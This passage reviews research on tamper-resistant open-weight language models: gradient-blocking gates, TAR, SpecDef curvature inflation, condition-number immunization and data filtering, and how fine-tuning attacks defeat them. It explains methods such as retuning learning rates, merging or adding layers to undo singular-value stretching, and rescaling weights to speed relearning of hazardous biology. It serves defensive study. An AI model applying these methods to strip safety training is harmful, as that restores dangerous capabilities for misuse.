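
Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, set out to make gradients vanish on purpose. Their "Unidirectional Safety Gate" is a pair of fixed layers after the model's last ordinary layer. Let $h$ be the row of activations that reaches the gate for one token. The first layer of the gate computes

$$O(h) = (h W h^{\top})\, h$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix. The bracket is a single number, so the layer only makes $h$ longer or shorter. Every term in this layer's gradient contains $hW$ or $hW^\top$. The defender therefore chooses a symmetric $W$ for which $hW$ is close to zero on harmful text, so that almost no gradient reaches the earlier layers. The second layer, called the inverse adapter, restores $h$ to its original length so that the model's outputs stay the same.

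The formula alone cannot both block the gradient and preserve the output. If $hW$ is exactly zero, the first layer outputs zero and the adapter cannot recover $h$. If $hW$ is small but nonzero, the two layers together return $h$ unchanged, and the exact gradient passes through them at full strength because the adapter magnifies it by as much as the first layer shrinks it.

The version that Huang and colleagues tested computes $\lVert hW\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$ and sets the gradient to zero if the ratio is at or below a threshold. In the 2018 terms, this is closer to a shattered gradient than a vanishing one, because the training code uses zero where the true gradient isn't zero.

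In the main test, harmful fine-tuning raised the attack success rate on an undefended Llama 3.1 model from 1% to 74%. With the gate, the rate stayed at 1%, and the attack did not change it in any of the six combinations of model and dataset. However, the attacker trained on harmful examples that the defender had already used to build the gate or set its threshold. The gate blocked the gradients of all these examples, and the attacker trained only the five layers in front of it, so almost nothing in the model could change. The test confirms that the gate works on known examples but is little evidence of how it handles harmful text that the defender has never seen. On the hardest dataset, the gate also blocked the gradients of 21% of the safe examples for one model and 31% for the other.

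Another experiment suggests that how well the gate works depends on the learning rate. Huang and colleagues trained a defended model on harmless data unlike the data used to set the threshold. The gate still blocked every harmful test example at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00004, but it blocked none at 0.0003. This shows that large updates can move the activations out of the region that the gate detects, although the experiment was not an attack.

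The defence also assumes the attacker leaves the gate in place. Huang and colleagues exclude attacks that delete, bypass, replace or retrain it, arguing that these attacks take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest merging the gate with neighbouring layers to make it harder to remove, but describe their work on this as preliminary. The assumption doesn't fit an ordinary open-weight release, where the attacker has the whole model and runs their own training code. Huang and colleagues call their setting "partially protected open-weight" and claim only that the gate can increase the resources an attacker needs.

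### How far the comparison holds

The two kinds of attacker solve different problems:

$$\text{image: } \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{fine-tuning: } \min_{A:\ \mathrm{cost}(A) \le b} L\big(A(\theta)\big)$$

The image attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to one image $x$ that raises the loss $\ell$ of a fixed network $f_\theta$. The fine-tuning attacker changes the weights $\theta$ and can use any training procedure $A$ within the budget $b$ to lower the loss $L$ on harmful data.

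An adversarial example proves that the network already had the weakness, because the attacker changes only the input. Successful fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model already had the capability, since the training may have taught it something new. Failed fine-tuning is also harder to interpret than a failed adversarial attack, because the model may really lack the knowledge the attacker is trying to recover. The 2018 results therefore can't establish that a tamper-resistant model has kept its knowledge. Establishing that requires evidence from the model itself, such as Qi and colleagues' finding that reordering the same training texts could make a failed attack on TAR succeed.

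The choice of optimizer matters more when an attacker fine-tunes a model's weights than when they perturb an image. For image attacks, Athalye and colleagues consider it far less important than using an iterative, gradient-based method at all. Against TAR, the learning rate and schedule have determined whether a fine-tuning attack succeeds. One likely reason for the difference is that image attacks keep the total change to the image within a small limit. Fine-tuning has no such limit, so a few oversized steps can ruin the model.

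Adversarial training, the method most like TAR, also did well in 2018. It simulates attacks on the classifier and trains it to label the resulting images correctly. The version by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it relied on obfuscated gradients. Training against simulated attacks therefore doesn't have to produce obfuscated gradients.

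The strength of the simulated attack seems crucial. The thermometer encoding paper also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The improved attack reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues blame the weak attack used in training, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one. TAR's short and similar simulated attacks carry the same risk. They also have far more to cover, because a fine-tuning attacker isn't confined to a small region around the released weights.

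Two of the warning signs have rough counterparts in fine-tuning. In TAR's tests, hundreds of extra steps did not lower the attacker's loss. This resembles an image attack that gains nothing from a higher limit on how much it can change the image. Kuo and colleagues obtained harmful answers without fine-tuning, much as some attackers do better without access to an image classifier's internals than with it. This second parallel is looser, because the harmful answers don't explain why fine-tuning had failed.

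### Defences that claim only to raise costs

Athalye and colleagues reject extra attack time as a measure of robustness. If an attack takes ten seconds on one classifier and one second on another, they write, "the robustness *has not increased*". By that standard, TAR's three- to sevenfold delay would not count as an increase in robustness.

This is too harsh for fine-tuning, where a defender can only make attacks harder, which is all that Tamirisa and colleagues claim for TAR. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", in which the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers. A defence that a skilled attacker can undo with a new learning rate may still be useful in the safety regime. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for tampering, includes a reduced attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, because several defences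 were designed for weaker attackers. Tuning the defences' settings generally made the models less harmful after this attack, but no defence withstood the full-strength version.

Other researchers directly measure how much fine-tuning an attack takes. *DETER* (2026), which suppresses a subject during pretraining, counts the fine-tuning tokens needed to match an unfiltered model and compares that count with the count for a model trained on filtered data. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) measures both tokens and elapsed time.

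A claim about how much work an attack takes must still hold when the attack changes. The designers of the random-resizing defence overlooked this when they said the attack that later defeated it was impossible to compute. *Locking Pretrained Weights* avoids part of the problem by comparing the defended and undefended models, each at its own best learning rate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* considers it unclear whether tamper resistance can ever impose "meaningful barriers to misuse".

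## Deliberately slowing fine-tuning, and the limits of doing so

TAR's designers wanted to make harmful abilities hard to restore, and disrupting the attacker's optimizer seems to have been a side effect. Rosati and colleagues disrupt the optimizer on purpose in their study of convergence rates. Their defence, SpecDef (short for Spectral Deformation), leaves every ability in the model but changes the weights so that ordinary fine-tuning diverges. They also prove that an informed attacker can undo defences of this type, using resources that grow in proportion to the size of the model.

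### The case for breaking the optimizer

Many people who remove a safeguard do so by accident. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that such fine-tuning lowered accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, by only about 10%, while refusals of harmful requests fell much more sharply. A developer who only checks whether the model still does its job would miss this change, but would have noticed if the training had ruined the model's performance within ten steps.

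The argument also covers careless or unskilled attackers. Someone who runs a standard script with its default settings may give up when the loss explodes, so a defence that only defeats those settings can still stop them.

Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef only for settings without adversaries, which they call the safety regime. It might also limit a developer's legal liability there. Their security regime covers motivated attackers with varying skill and money, except those who could afford to train a model from scratch or copy the defended model's abilities into another model.

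Even there, SpecDef has the serious drawback of blocking harmless fine-tuning as well. An honest developer who wants to adapt the model has to undo the defence first, which leaves the safeguards as fragile as before. The argument about unskilled attackers also has a weak point, because one skilled attacker can publish a repaired copy for everyone else to download.

### How SpecDef works

The theory starts from a bound on curvature, usually written $L$. To keep it apart from the loss, the formulas below write the loss as $\mathcal{L}$. The bound limits how much the gradient can change between two settings of the weights:

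$$\lVert \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta') \rVert \le L\,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

If $g$ is the gradient at $\theta$, the loss after one step of gradient descent satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta - \eta g) \le \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \eta\Big(1 - \frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\lVert g \rVert^2$$

The guaranteed improvement is largest when the learning rate $\eta$ is $1/L$, and it disappears at $2/L$. An attacker who wants guaranteed progress therefore has to use a rate near $1/L$. If $L$ grows by a factor of 10,000, the best rate and the guaranteed improvement for a gradient of the same size both shrink by that factor.

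Momentum reduces the damage. For Nesterov's accelerated method on a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), the number of steps that suffices to bring the loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert^2}{\epsilon}}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_*$ the minimum. A 10,000-fold rise in $L$ then multiplies the number of steps by 100. These formulas describe the worst case, though, and a particular attack can be much faster than its guarantee. The stronger part of the argument is practical, since SpecDef tries to push $1/L$ below the lowest rate at which a language model still learns. That rate is about 0.000001 for many models, but Rosati and colleagues give 0.0000001 for the smallest one they tested.

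To raise $L$, SpecDef enlarges the singular values (the stretching factors) of some weight matrices. Any weight matrix can be written as $\theta = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ lists the singular values and $U$ and $V$ hold the corresponding directions. The defender multiplies the $k$ largest values by a multiplier $\alpha$, which gives a new list $\tilde\Sigma$, and adds a layer that cancels the change:

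$$\theta' = U\tilde\Sigma V^\top, \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{comp}} = U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top, \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{comp}}\,\theta' = \theta$$

The two matrices together do what the original did, apart from rounding errors. The defender makes this edit once, before release, without any training. For ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the edit took less than 15 seconds.

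A three-layer network with one weight per layer shows why a large weight makes the loss steep. Its output is $\theta_3\theta_2\theta_1 x$. The slope with respect to $\theta_3$ is $\theta_2\theta_1 x$, and this slope changes at a rate of $\theta_2 x$ as $\theta_1 $ moves. The middle weight therefore appears in the curvature between the other two. In a real network, parts of the Hessian have the form $ABC$, where $B$ is a weight matrix and $A$ and $C$ come from the rest of the network. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of the Hessian, $\sigma_1(\nabla^2\mathcal{L})$, satisfies

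$$\sigma_1(\nabla^2\mathcal{L}) \ge \sigma_{r_1}(A)\;\sigma_1(B)\;\sigma_{r_2}(C)\,\cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the $r$-th largest singular value, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ can be chosen to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The angles $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ measure how well the directions that $B$ stretches most line up with those that matter in $A$ and $C$. If the directions are perpendicular, a cosine is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. SpecDef therefore stretches several directions in several layers. Since $L$ is at least $\sigma_1(\nabla^2\mathcal{L})$, a defender who enlarges $B$ also raises $L$, as long as the directions line up.

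Adam divides out the size of the gradient, but stretching a matrix still acts like a higher learning rate, as it did when Rosati and colleagues rescaled the earlier defences. With a multiplier of 10,000, even a learning rate of 0.000001 can move the model as far in the stretched directions as a rate of 0.01 would move the original model. This explains both the divergence and why a small multiplier can speed up an attack instead of stopping it.

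### What the tests found

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on Llama 3.1-8B by scaling up the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Their attacks used AdamW with three random seeds per learning rate. A run ended when the model scored above 60% on the attacker's task or when its perplexity doubled, which they counted as divergence. In the biology test, they first applied an unlearning method called ELM, which lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 20.4%. In the other test, the attacker trained the model to give harmful answers. The table compares the average number of steps without SpecDef with the outcome at a multiplier of 10,000.

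| Learning rate | Biology, no SpecDef | Biology, multiplier 10,000 | Harmful answers, no SpecDef | Harmful answers, multiplier 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 120 steps | All runs diverged | 293 steps | One or two of three diverged |
| 0.000005 | 33 steps | All runs diverged | 96 steps | One or two of three diverged |
| 0.000008 | 26 steps | All runs diverged | 76 steps | One or two of three diverged |
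| 0.00001 | 26 steps | All runs diverged | 63 steps | One or two of three diverged |
| 0.00003 | 33 steps | All runs diverged | 40 steps | All runs diverged |

In the biology test, SpecDef succeeded at every learning rate, usually within ten steps, while none of the ten earlier defences in the same study succeeded at every rate. The result for harmful answers is much weaker. At the four lower rates, runs lasted only 10 to 13 steps on average, so any run that didn't diverge must have ended because it passed 60%. The attack therefore succeeded in at least one run at each of these rates, several times faster than on the undefended model, and an attacker could get this result by trying another seed. Only a multiplier of one million made every run diverge at every rate.

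Doubled perplexity is a fairly low threshold for calling a model broken. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it doubles when the loss rises by about 0.69. The low biology scores after the attacks, between 19% and 22%, don't show whether the model was broken, because it scored 20.4% before them. The results also don't show what would have happened if the attacker had continued fine-tuning. In Kalra and Barkeshli's small networks, some loss spikes were temporary.

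The tests on Llama also went no lower than a learning rate of 0.000001. Lower rates may not train an ordinary language model, but they might work on the defended one, at least in the stretched directions, because SpecDef multiplies the effect of each step there. Testing lower rates would show whether the defence leaves any workable setting for AdamW.

SpecDef hardly affects what the model can do before an attack. Rosati and colleagues measured general knowledge, reasoning and common sense at multipliers of up to one billion, and no score changed by more than one point. TAR, by comparison, lowered the general knowledge score by 12.6 points.

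The defence also worked on GPT-OSS-20B when the attacker used LoRA. The undefended model reached the target score in 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000, all runs diverged within ten steps at all three learning rates. At the lowest rate, a multiplier of 1,000 was worse than no defence, because the runs that didn't diverge reached the target in about 16 steps instead of 580.

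Optimizers that take curvature into account did not overcome SpecDef at high multipliers. On the biology task, Sophia diverged in every run at a multiplier of 1,000, AdaHessian at 10,000 and Muon at 100,000. Muon worked best, and at a multiplier of 1,000 and its highest learning rate, it reached 60% in 140 steps on average, compared with 316 without SpecDef. Sophia and AdaHessian probably failed partly because they estimate curvature for each weight separately, while SpecDef stretches directions that combine many weights. Rosati and colleagues also tried simple rescaling and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits, but both immediately made the model numerically unstable.

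The tests also covered image generation. After an attacker used LoRA to retrain Stable Diffusion to produce nudity, a version whose developer had only erased the concept produced nudity for about 119 of 205 prompts. The number fell to about 62 with an earlier defence called IMMA and to zero with SpecDef. But a model that has broken down also produces no nudity, so the zero may only confirm that training diverged.

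### The limit theorem and its price

An attacker who recognises SpecDef can easily undo it. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that combining each altered layer with the layer that cancels it restores the original weights. They did not try to hide the change better, because they could prove that hiding it would not be enough.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that a defender can raise the curvature without limit, while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged, only by changing the weight matrices. This assumes that the inputs have a bounded size and that the network's other components do not greatly amplify small differences or bend sharply. The basic theorem covers simple feed-forward networks, and Rosati and colleagues extend it to transformers, the usual design for language models, under further technical conditions.

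The second part gives the cost of reversing such a change. Let $M$ be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network with $n$ layers. By adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers, an attacker can reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

without changing what the model computes. If $M$ is one million, $k = 2$ reduces it to 1,000 and $k = 3$ to 100. The size of the model grows in proportion to $k$, but the $k$ that the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of $M$. A defender who squares the multiplier should therefore only about double the attacker's cost. The attacker has to know what kind of defence they are facing, but they don't need the original weights.

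The theorem guarantees smaller singular values, but experiments are still needed to show that training recovers. Rosati and colleagues defended a single layer of Llama 3.1-8B. One added layer was enough to restore training at a multiplier of 100,000, two at one million and three at one billion. These attacks passed 60% on WMDP-Bio in 130, 100 and 30 steps respectively, compared with 80 steps for the model without SpecDef.

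The defence is harder to undo when it covers every layer. Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model with a safeguard that makes it produce nothing in response to harmful requests. Ten steps of fine-tuning removed the safeguard without SpecDef. With SpecDef, the attacker had to enlarge the model by the following factors before training worked again.

| Multiplier | Increase in parameters |
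|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | About 6 times |
| 10,000,000 | About 10 times |

These factors are relative to the defended model, which SpecDef had already enlarged from 360 to 876 million parameters. At the highest multiplier, ten, the attacker's model had 4.99 billion parameters, 5.7 times as many as the defended model. The ratio may be below ten because the count ignores some layers, such as the output layer. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

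The slowdown grew faster than the logarithm of the multiplier. Raising the multiplier from 100,000 to ten million increases its logarithm by 40%, but the slowdown went from a factor of 4 to a factor of 10. Rosati and colleagues explain that moderately large singular values multiply together across many layers, so the attacker has to reduce them further than in the test with a single defended layer.

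A home computer can still run the attack on a model this small. On a large model, the same proportional increase could stop an attacker with little money. If a 70-billion-parameter model also had to grow to 14 times its original size, the attacker would be training almost a trillion parameters. Nobody has tested the attack at that scale, and against SpecDef itself, an attacker can avoid the overhead entirely by combining the paired layers. The measured overhead is better read as an upper limit on what a well-hidden version could impose. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such defences may deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state that wants to develop weapons.

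### Whether the theorem applies to TAR

Rosati and colleagues write that their attack applies to any defence that maximizes the time harmful training takes, but their theorem covers only defences that leave the outputs nearly unchanged and can raise the largest curvature to any chosen level. TAR changes the outputs a great deal, as its collapse on school mathematics shows, and its training gives the defender no direct control over the curvature.

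The attack in the theorem works by reducing very large singular values, so it also has little to reduce in TAR, which adds none to the original model's weight matrices.

Rosati and colleagues extend their conclusion beyond the theorem by arguing that raising the curvature is the only practical way to slow training. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't prove the conclusion for every possible defence. It also doesn't cover a model that is slow to retrain because it has to learn missing facts.

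TAR is still not secure, because changing the learning rate already defeats it within 126 steps. The theorem is more useful for judging a stronger successor designed to make training diverge at every workable learning rate. If its designers tried to do this by raising the curvature without limit while keeping the model's outputs the same, they would eventually have to enlarge the weight matrices, and the attack would then apply.

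### Slowing only harmful training

A defence for the safety regime should stop harmful fine-tuning and leave harmless fine-tuning alone. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* gives conditions under which this is possible in a simple case. The model multiplies its inputs by a feature matrix $\theta$, which the defender chooses, and the attacker trains only a linear layer on top, with a squared-error loss. The Hessians for harmful and harmless training are then

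$$H_{\mathrm{harm}} = \theta^\top K_{\mathrm{harm}}\,\theta, \qquad H_{\mathrm{safe}} = \theta^\top K_{\mathrm{safe}}\,\theta$$

where each $K$ describes how the inputs for that task vary and which inputs vary together. The defender looks for a $\theta$ that gives the harmful Hessian a high condition number and the harmless one a low condition number, while preserving accuracy on the harmless task.

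Suppose there are two inputs. In the harmful data both vary equally, so $K_{\mathrm{harm}}$ has 1 and 1 on its diagonal. In the harmless data the second varies more, so $K_{\mathrm{safe}}$ has 1 and 100. If the defender divides the second input by 10, the diagonal of the harmless Hessian becomes 1 and 1, and that of the harmful one becomes 1 and 0.01. The condition number falls from 100 to 1 for harmless training and rises from 1 to 100 for harmful training. But if the two $K$ matrices were the same, the two Hessians would be the same for every $\theta$, and the defender could not slow one kind of training without slowing the other.

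The tests used ordinary tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones. The table gives the factor by which the defence multiplied each condition number. The first two rows compare the defended features with the raw inputs, and the last two compare the defended model with the original one.

| Model and harmless task | Stand-in for the harmful task | Harmful condition number | Harmless condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
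| Linear model, predicting lot sizes | Predicting house prices | × 18.9 | × 0.05 |
| Linear model, recognising one digit | Recognising another digit | × 6.3 | × 0.15 |
| ResNet18, classifying ImageNet photographs | Recognising car models | × 2.4 | × 0.70 |
| ViT, classifying ImageNet photographs | Recognising car models | × 7.9 | × 0.32 |

The defence did distinguish between the tasks, but its effect on ResNet18 was small. ResNet18's accuracy on ImageNet also fell from 68.2% to 62.4%, while ViT's rose by one percentage point. The theory doesn't cover these two deep networks. In the linear case, the house-price experiment let the attacker choose the best step size at every step, so a badly chosen learning rate can't explain the result. The result still depends on the attacker using gradient descent. With a squared-error loss, an attacker can instead find the best linear layer directly by solving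 a system of equations, and the condition number then matters only if it is high enough to cause rounding errors.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* points out that a high condition number isn't enough even against gradient descent. In the two-weight example with curvatures of 1 and 10,000, an attacker whose error lies entirely in the steep direction can remove it in a single step. BECON, the defence proposed there, therefore also tries to surround the released weights with a plateau, a region where the harmful loss stays high but slopes very little. In training, it takes a trial step of length $\rho$ in the direction that reduces the harmful loss fastest, and penalizes the resulting improvement, which is approximately

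$$\rho\,\lVert \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harm}}(\theta) \rVert$$

To raise the condition number without computing the Hessian, BECON splits a batch of harmful examples into small groups and uses each group's squared gradient as a rough measure of curvature. It then increases the largest of these values and decreases the smallest. This partly conflicts with the plateau term, which shrinks gradients, while the condition-number term makes the largest one grow.

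The theory behind BECON assumes gradient descent on a loss with positive curvature in every direction, which a language model's loss doesn't have. Adam would still lower the loss slowly on a plateau, because a step of a given length has little effect where the slope is small. But Adam takes steps of its usual size even where gradients are tiny, so the delay depends on how far the plateau extends, and BECON's trial step checks only a distance of $\rho$.

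Rosati and colleagues suggest another way for SpecDef to spare harmless training: stretching the directions that harmful text activates, which would make the loss steep mainly for that text. This again requires harmful and harmless text to activate different directions, which is doubtful for hazardous biology and an ordinary virology course. Refusals may be easier to protect. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that the curvature of the safety task is concentrated in fewer directions than that of an ordinary task, so a defender might be able to act on those directions and leave most others alone.

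*Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety* (Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues, July 2026) addresses this problem. A distribution here is a kind of data, such as harmful text, and a finite-sample guarantee accounts for the defender having only a limited number of examples of it. In their later paper on information content, Rosati and colleagues describe this work as changing the curvature without changing the model's function, with guarantees that hold under specified attack assumptions. Such a guarantee can be useful in the safety regime, where most people train in predictable ways, but in the security regime it protects the model only if the assumptions also cover attackers who rescale the weights before training.

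## Whether removing information makes recovery slow

SpecDef leaves every ability in place and disrupts the attacker's training process. Developers who use unlearning or data filtering instead try to leave nothing for the attacker to recover, and they expect relearning the material to take a long time. This works only if the knowledge is really gone and a model without it learns it slowly.

### Recovery after training on unrelated data

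Qi and colleagues propose a test of whether the knowledge is gone. If a model has lost the information it needs for a task, training it on data that contains nothing about the task shouldn't bring the ability back, so if the ability returns, the information was still in the weights.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested this on image classifiers. They made the classifiers unlearn a chosen set of training images, which lowered accuracy on those images to about 50%. They then fine-tuned the classifiers only on the images meant to be retained, and accuracy on the unlearned images rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a classifier trained from scratch without the unlearned images, so the retained images alone couldn't have taught the missing answers.

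TAR did badly on a similar test. Qi and colleagues trained the second released TAR model for 1,000 steps on the general text that its designers had used to preserve harmless abilities. They used the gentler learning-rate schedule that had removed the loss spike in their other attack. The model regained most of its lost WMDP-Bio score, both with the original code and with Hugging Face's trainer. This took almost three times as much computation as the same attack using biology text, but required no hazardous data.

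RepNoise failed after even less fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the defended model on two different sets of 100 harmless examples, repeating each set 25 times. One set taught the model to play an "absolutely obedient agent" that begins its answers by agreeing. The other consisted of ordinary questions and answers from a public dataset called Alpaca. After training on either set, the model largely went back to answering harmful questions.

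Neither experiment included a model that had never learned the material, so both are weaker evidence than the test on image classifiers. A model can also learn from related data. For example, an article about the immune system may help it answer a question about viruses. Qi and colleagues consider TAR's general text irrelevant to hazardous biology, but it is hard to be sure of that for 42,426 documents, and TAR's designers had once accidentally left a lot of biology in their harmless data. The Alpaca examples weren't a random sample, because the selection method picks harmless examples that resemble harmful ones inside the model. RepNoise's main test measures willingness to answer as well as knowledge, and training on a hundred examples of following instructions could make a model more willing to answer without restoring any facts.

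Qi and colleagues also found that, with some settings and random seeds, fine-tuning the TAR model on biology text restored its scores on the chemistry and computer-security parts of WMDP as well as the biology part. This is harder to explain as teaching. Biology papers don't teach computer security, so the model must already have had that ability. TAR's biology version was never meant to remove it, so the low scores before fine-tuning suggest that the defence had disrupted the model's answers quite generally. The low biology score may have had the same cause.

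The first TAR model scored over 45% in a chat format without further training, so further training can't have taught it the answers. But changing the format also affects scores for reasons unrelated to knowledge. When Qi and colleagues added the chat format to the undefended model, its score, measured from the probabilities of the answer letters, fell from 71.1% to 56.5%, although the model knew as much biology as before.

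Qi and colleagues' test can provide evidence against a claim of removal but cannot confirm one, because a model that does not recover the information after training on one unrelated dataset might still recover it after training on another, or with a different optimizer.

### Filtering hazardous text out of the training data

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with text about hazardous biology and some without. Their filter flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 listed technical terms. The strong version discards every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main training phase and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. In the weak version, a classifier rechecks the flagged documents in the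 final phase and restores the harmless ones. In a test on labelled documents, the term list caught 98% of the hazardous papers.

The filtered models are the best candidates so far for models that really lack the knowledge, but some of it remains. O'Brien and colleagues first removed 405 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions because three other language models could pick the right answers without seeing the questions. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered one 34.7% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed about half of the score above chance. When the models judged each answer separately instead of comparing four options, the filtered ones scored no better than chance. Filtering hardly affected general knowledge.

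A lack of practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the low scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 documents of harmless multiple-choice material, and each model's score on hazardous biology rose by only about two points.

Fine-tuning on unrelated data (Wikipedia articles) also did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that redirects the model's activations on harmful text.

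In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from scientific papers about hazardous biology. They ran it four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The filtered models resisted it better than the unfiltered model and the models with circuit breaking, and they estimate that filtered models withstand more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences. However, all four runs used the same learning rate and batch size, so the result is weak evidence about other settings. They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

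Rosati and colleagues' learning-rate sweep seems to contradict this, because the filtered model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio after 126 steps at the highest rate. But they trained the model on WMDP questions and included guessable questions in the score, while O'Brien and colleagues trained it on papers and excluded guessable questions. A model could quickly improve on this test without learning most of the biology behind it.

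Filtering seems to work for facts but much less well for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked a small model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than its counterpart trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a model needs precise facts to give hazardous scientific advice, and that these come from a small part of the training data, whereas it can learn a toxic style or a habit of compliance from almost any text.

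### Zero information and one step of training

Rosati and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper on information content, ask whether the absence of information can guarantee slow recovery. They measure information as mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = H(B) - H(B \mid A)$$

Here $H(B)$ is the uncertainty about $B$, measured as entropy, and $H(B \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $A$ is known. If knowing $A$ doesn't reduce the uncertainty about $B$, the mutual information is zero.

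For filtering, $A$ is the trained weights and $B$ is the hazardous dataset, which the theory treats as a random sample. If the filter discards the whole sample and the rest of the training is independent of it, the mutual information is zero. For unlearning, $A$ is the model's internal representation of an input and $B$ is the correct answer. Zero mutual information then means that no method can predict the answer from that representation better than by guessing from how common each answer is.

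A model with a single weight $a$ shows how little this guarantees. The input $x$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct label is $y = x$, and the model represents the input as $ax$. The developer releases the model with $a = 0$, so the representation is 0 for both inputs and has no mutual information with the label. An attacker who trains the model with a squared-error loss faces

$$L(a) = \tfrac12 (a-1)^2, \qquad L'(0) = -1$$

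One gradient step of size 1 moves $a$ from 0 to 1. The model is now right every time.

A minimum recovery time calculated from mutual information alone has to hold for every model with the same amount of information. The one-weight model has zero mutual information and recovers in a single update, so the minimum at zero can't be more than one update, which guarantees nothing because any attack needs at least one.

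Recovery is fast in this example because the input already contains the answer and the model lacks only the weight that passes it on. A language model trained on ordinary biology may be in a similar position for some hazardous questions. For others it would have to learn many separate facts, a case the example doesn't represent well. The proof rules out a guarantee that covers all models, but not one that makes assumptions about the kind of model and the attack. Rosati and colleagues say a useful guarantee needs such assumptions.

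Their argument from rescaling applies to real language models too. Rescaling the query and key weights against each other changes how gradient descent moves but not the outputs. It doesn't change the information in the weights either, since anyone who knows the factor can reverse the edit. A minimum based only on information must therefore hold for the fastest of all the rescaled versions:

$$B \le \inf_{g}\, \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta_g; A)$$

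where $B$ is now the guaranteed minimum, $\theta_g$ is a rescaled copy of the released weights and $\tau^{\epsilon}$ is its recovery time under the attack $A$. The minimum can still be high if every rescaled copy is slow to train, but showing that requires knowledge of the training process.

Rosati and colleagues also show how much the scale can matter when information is exactly zero. They attached a small trainable layer to a frozen language model with 160 million parameters and set the layer to output zero for every input. At the largest scale, the attacker typically needed one update to reach 70% accuracy on a news-sorting task. At a fiftieth of that scale, it took about 306 updates, and at a hundredth, the attacker did not reach 70% within 500. All versions gave identical outputs before the attack, and a higher learning rate would have made the slow ones train exactly like the fast one.

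The order of the training data can also change recovery time without changing the amount of information. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and trains on 20 examples, each of which moves the weight halfway to that example's target. One hazardous example has the target $y$, which is 1 or −1, and the other 19 have the target 0. If the hazardous example comes last, the weight ends at $0.5y$. If it comes first, the later examples shrink the weight to about a millionth of $y$. In both cases $y$ can be read from the sign of the weight, so the weight holds the same information. But an attacker who trains on the hazardous example at a learning rate of 0.1 needs 12 updates to bring the loss below 0.01 if that example originally came last, and 19 if it came first. In experiments with the 160-million-parameter model, relearning also tended to be faster when the target material had come later in training.

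### The rescaled filtered model

Rosati and colleagues then tried rescaling on O'Brien and colleagues' models. They fine-tuned the strongly filtered model and the unfiltered one on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions, using 293 steps of plain gradient descent and three random seeds. They kept another 100 questions for testing. They multiplied the query weights by the rescaling factor in the table and divided the key weights by it.

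| Model | Rescaling factor | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on held-out questions (%) | Median updates to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

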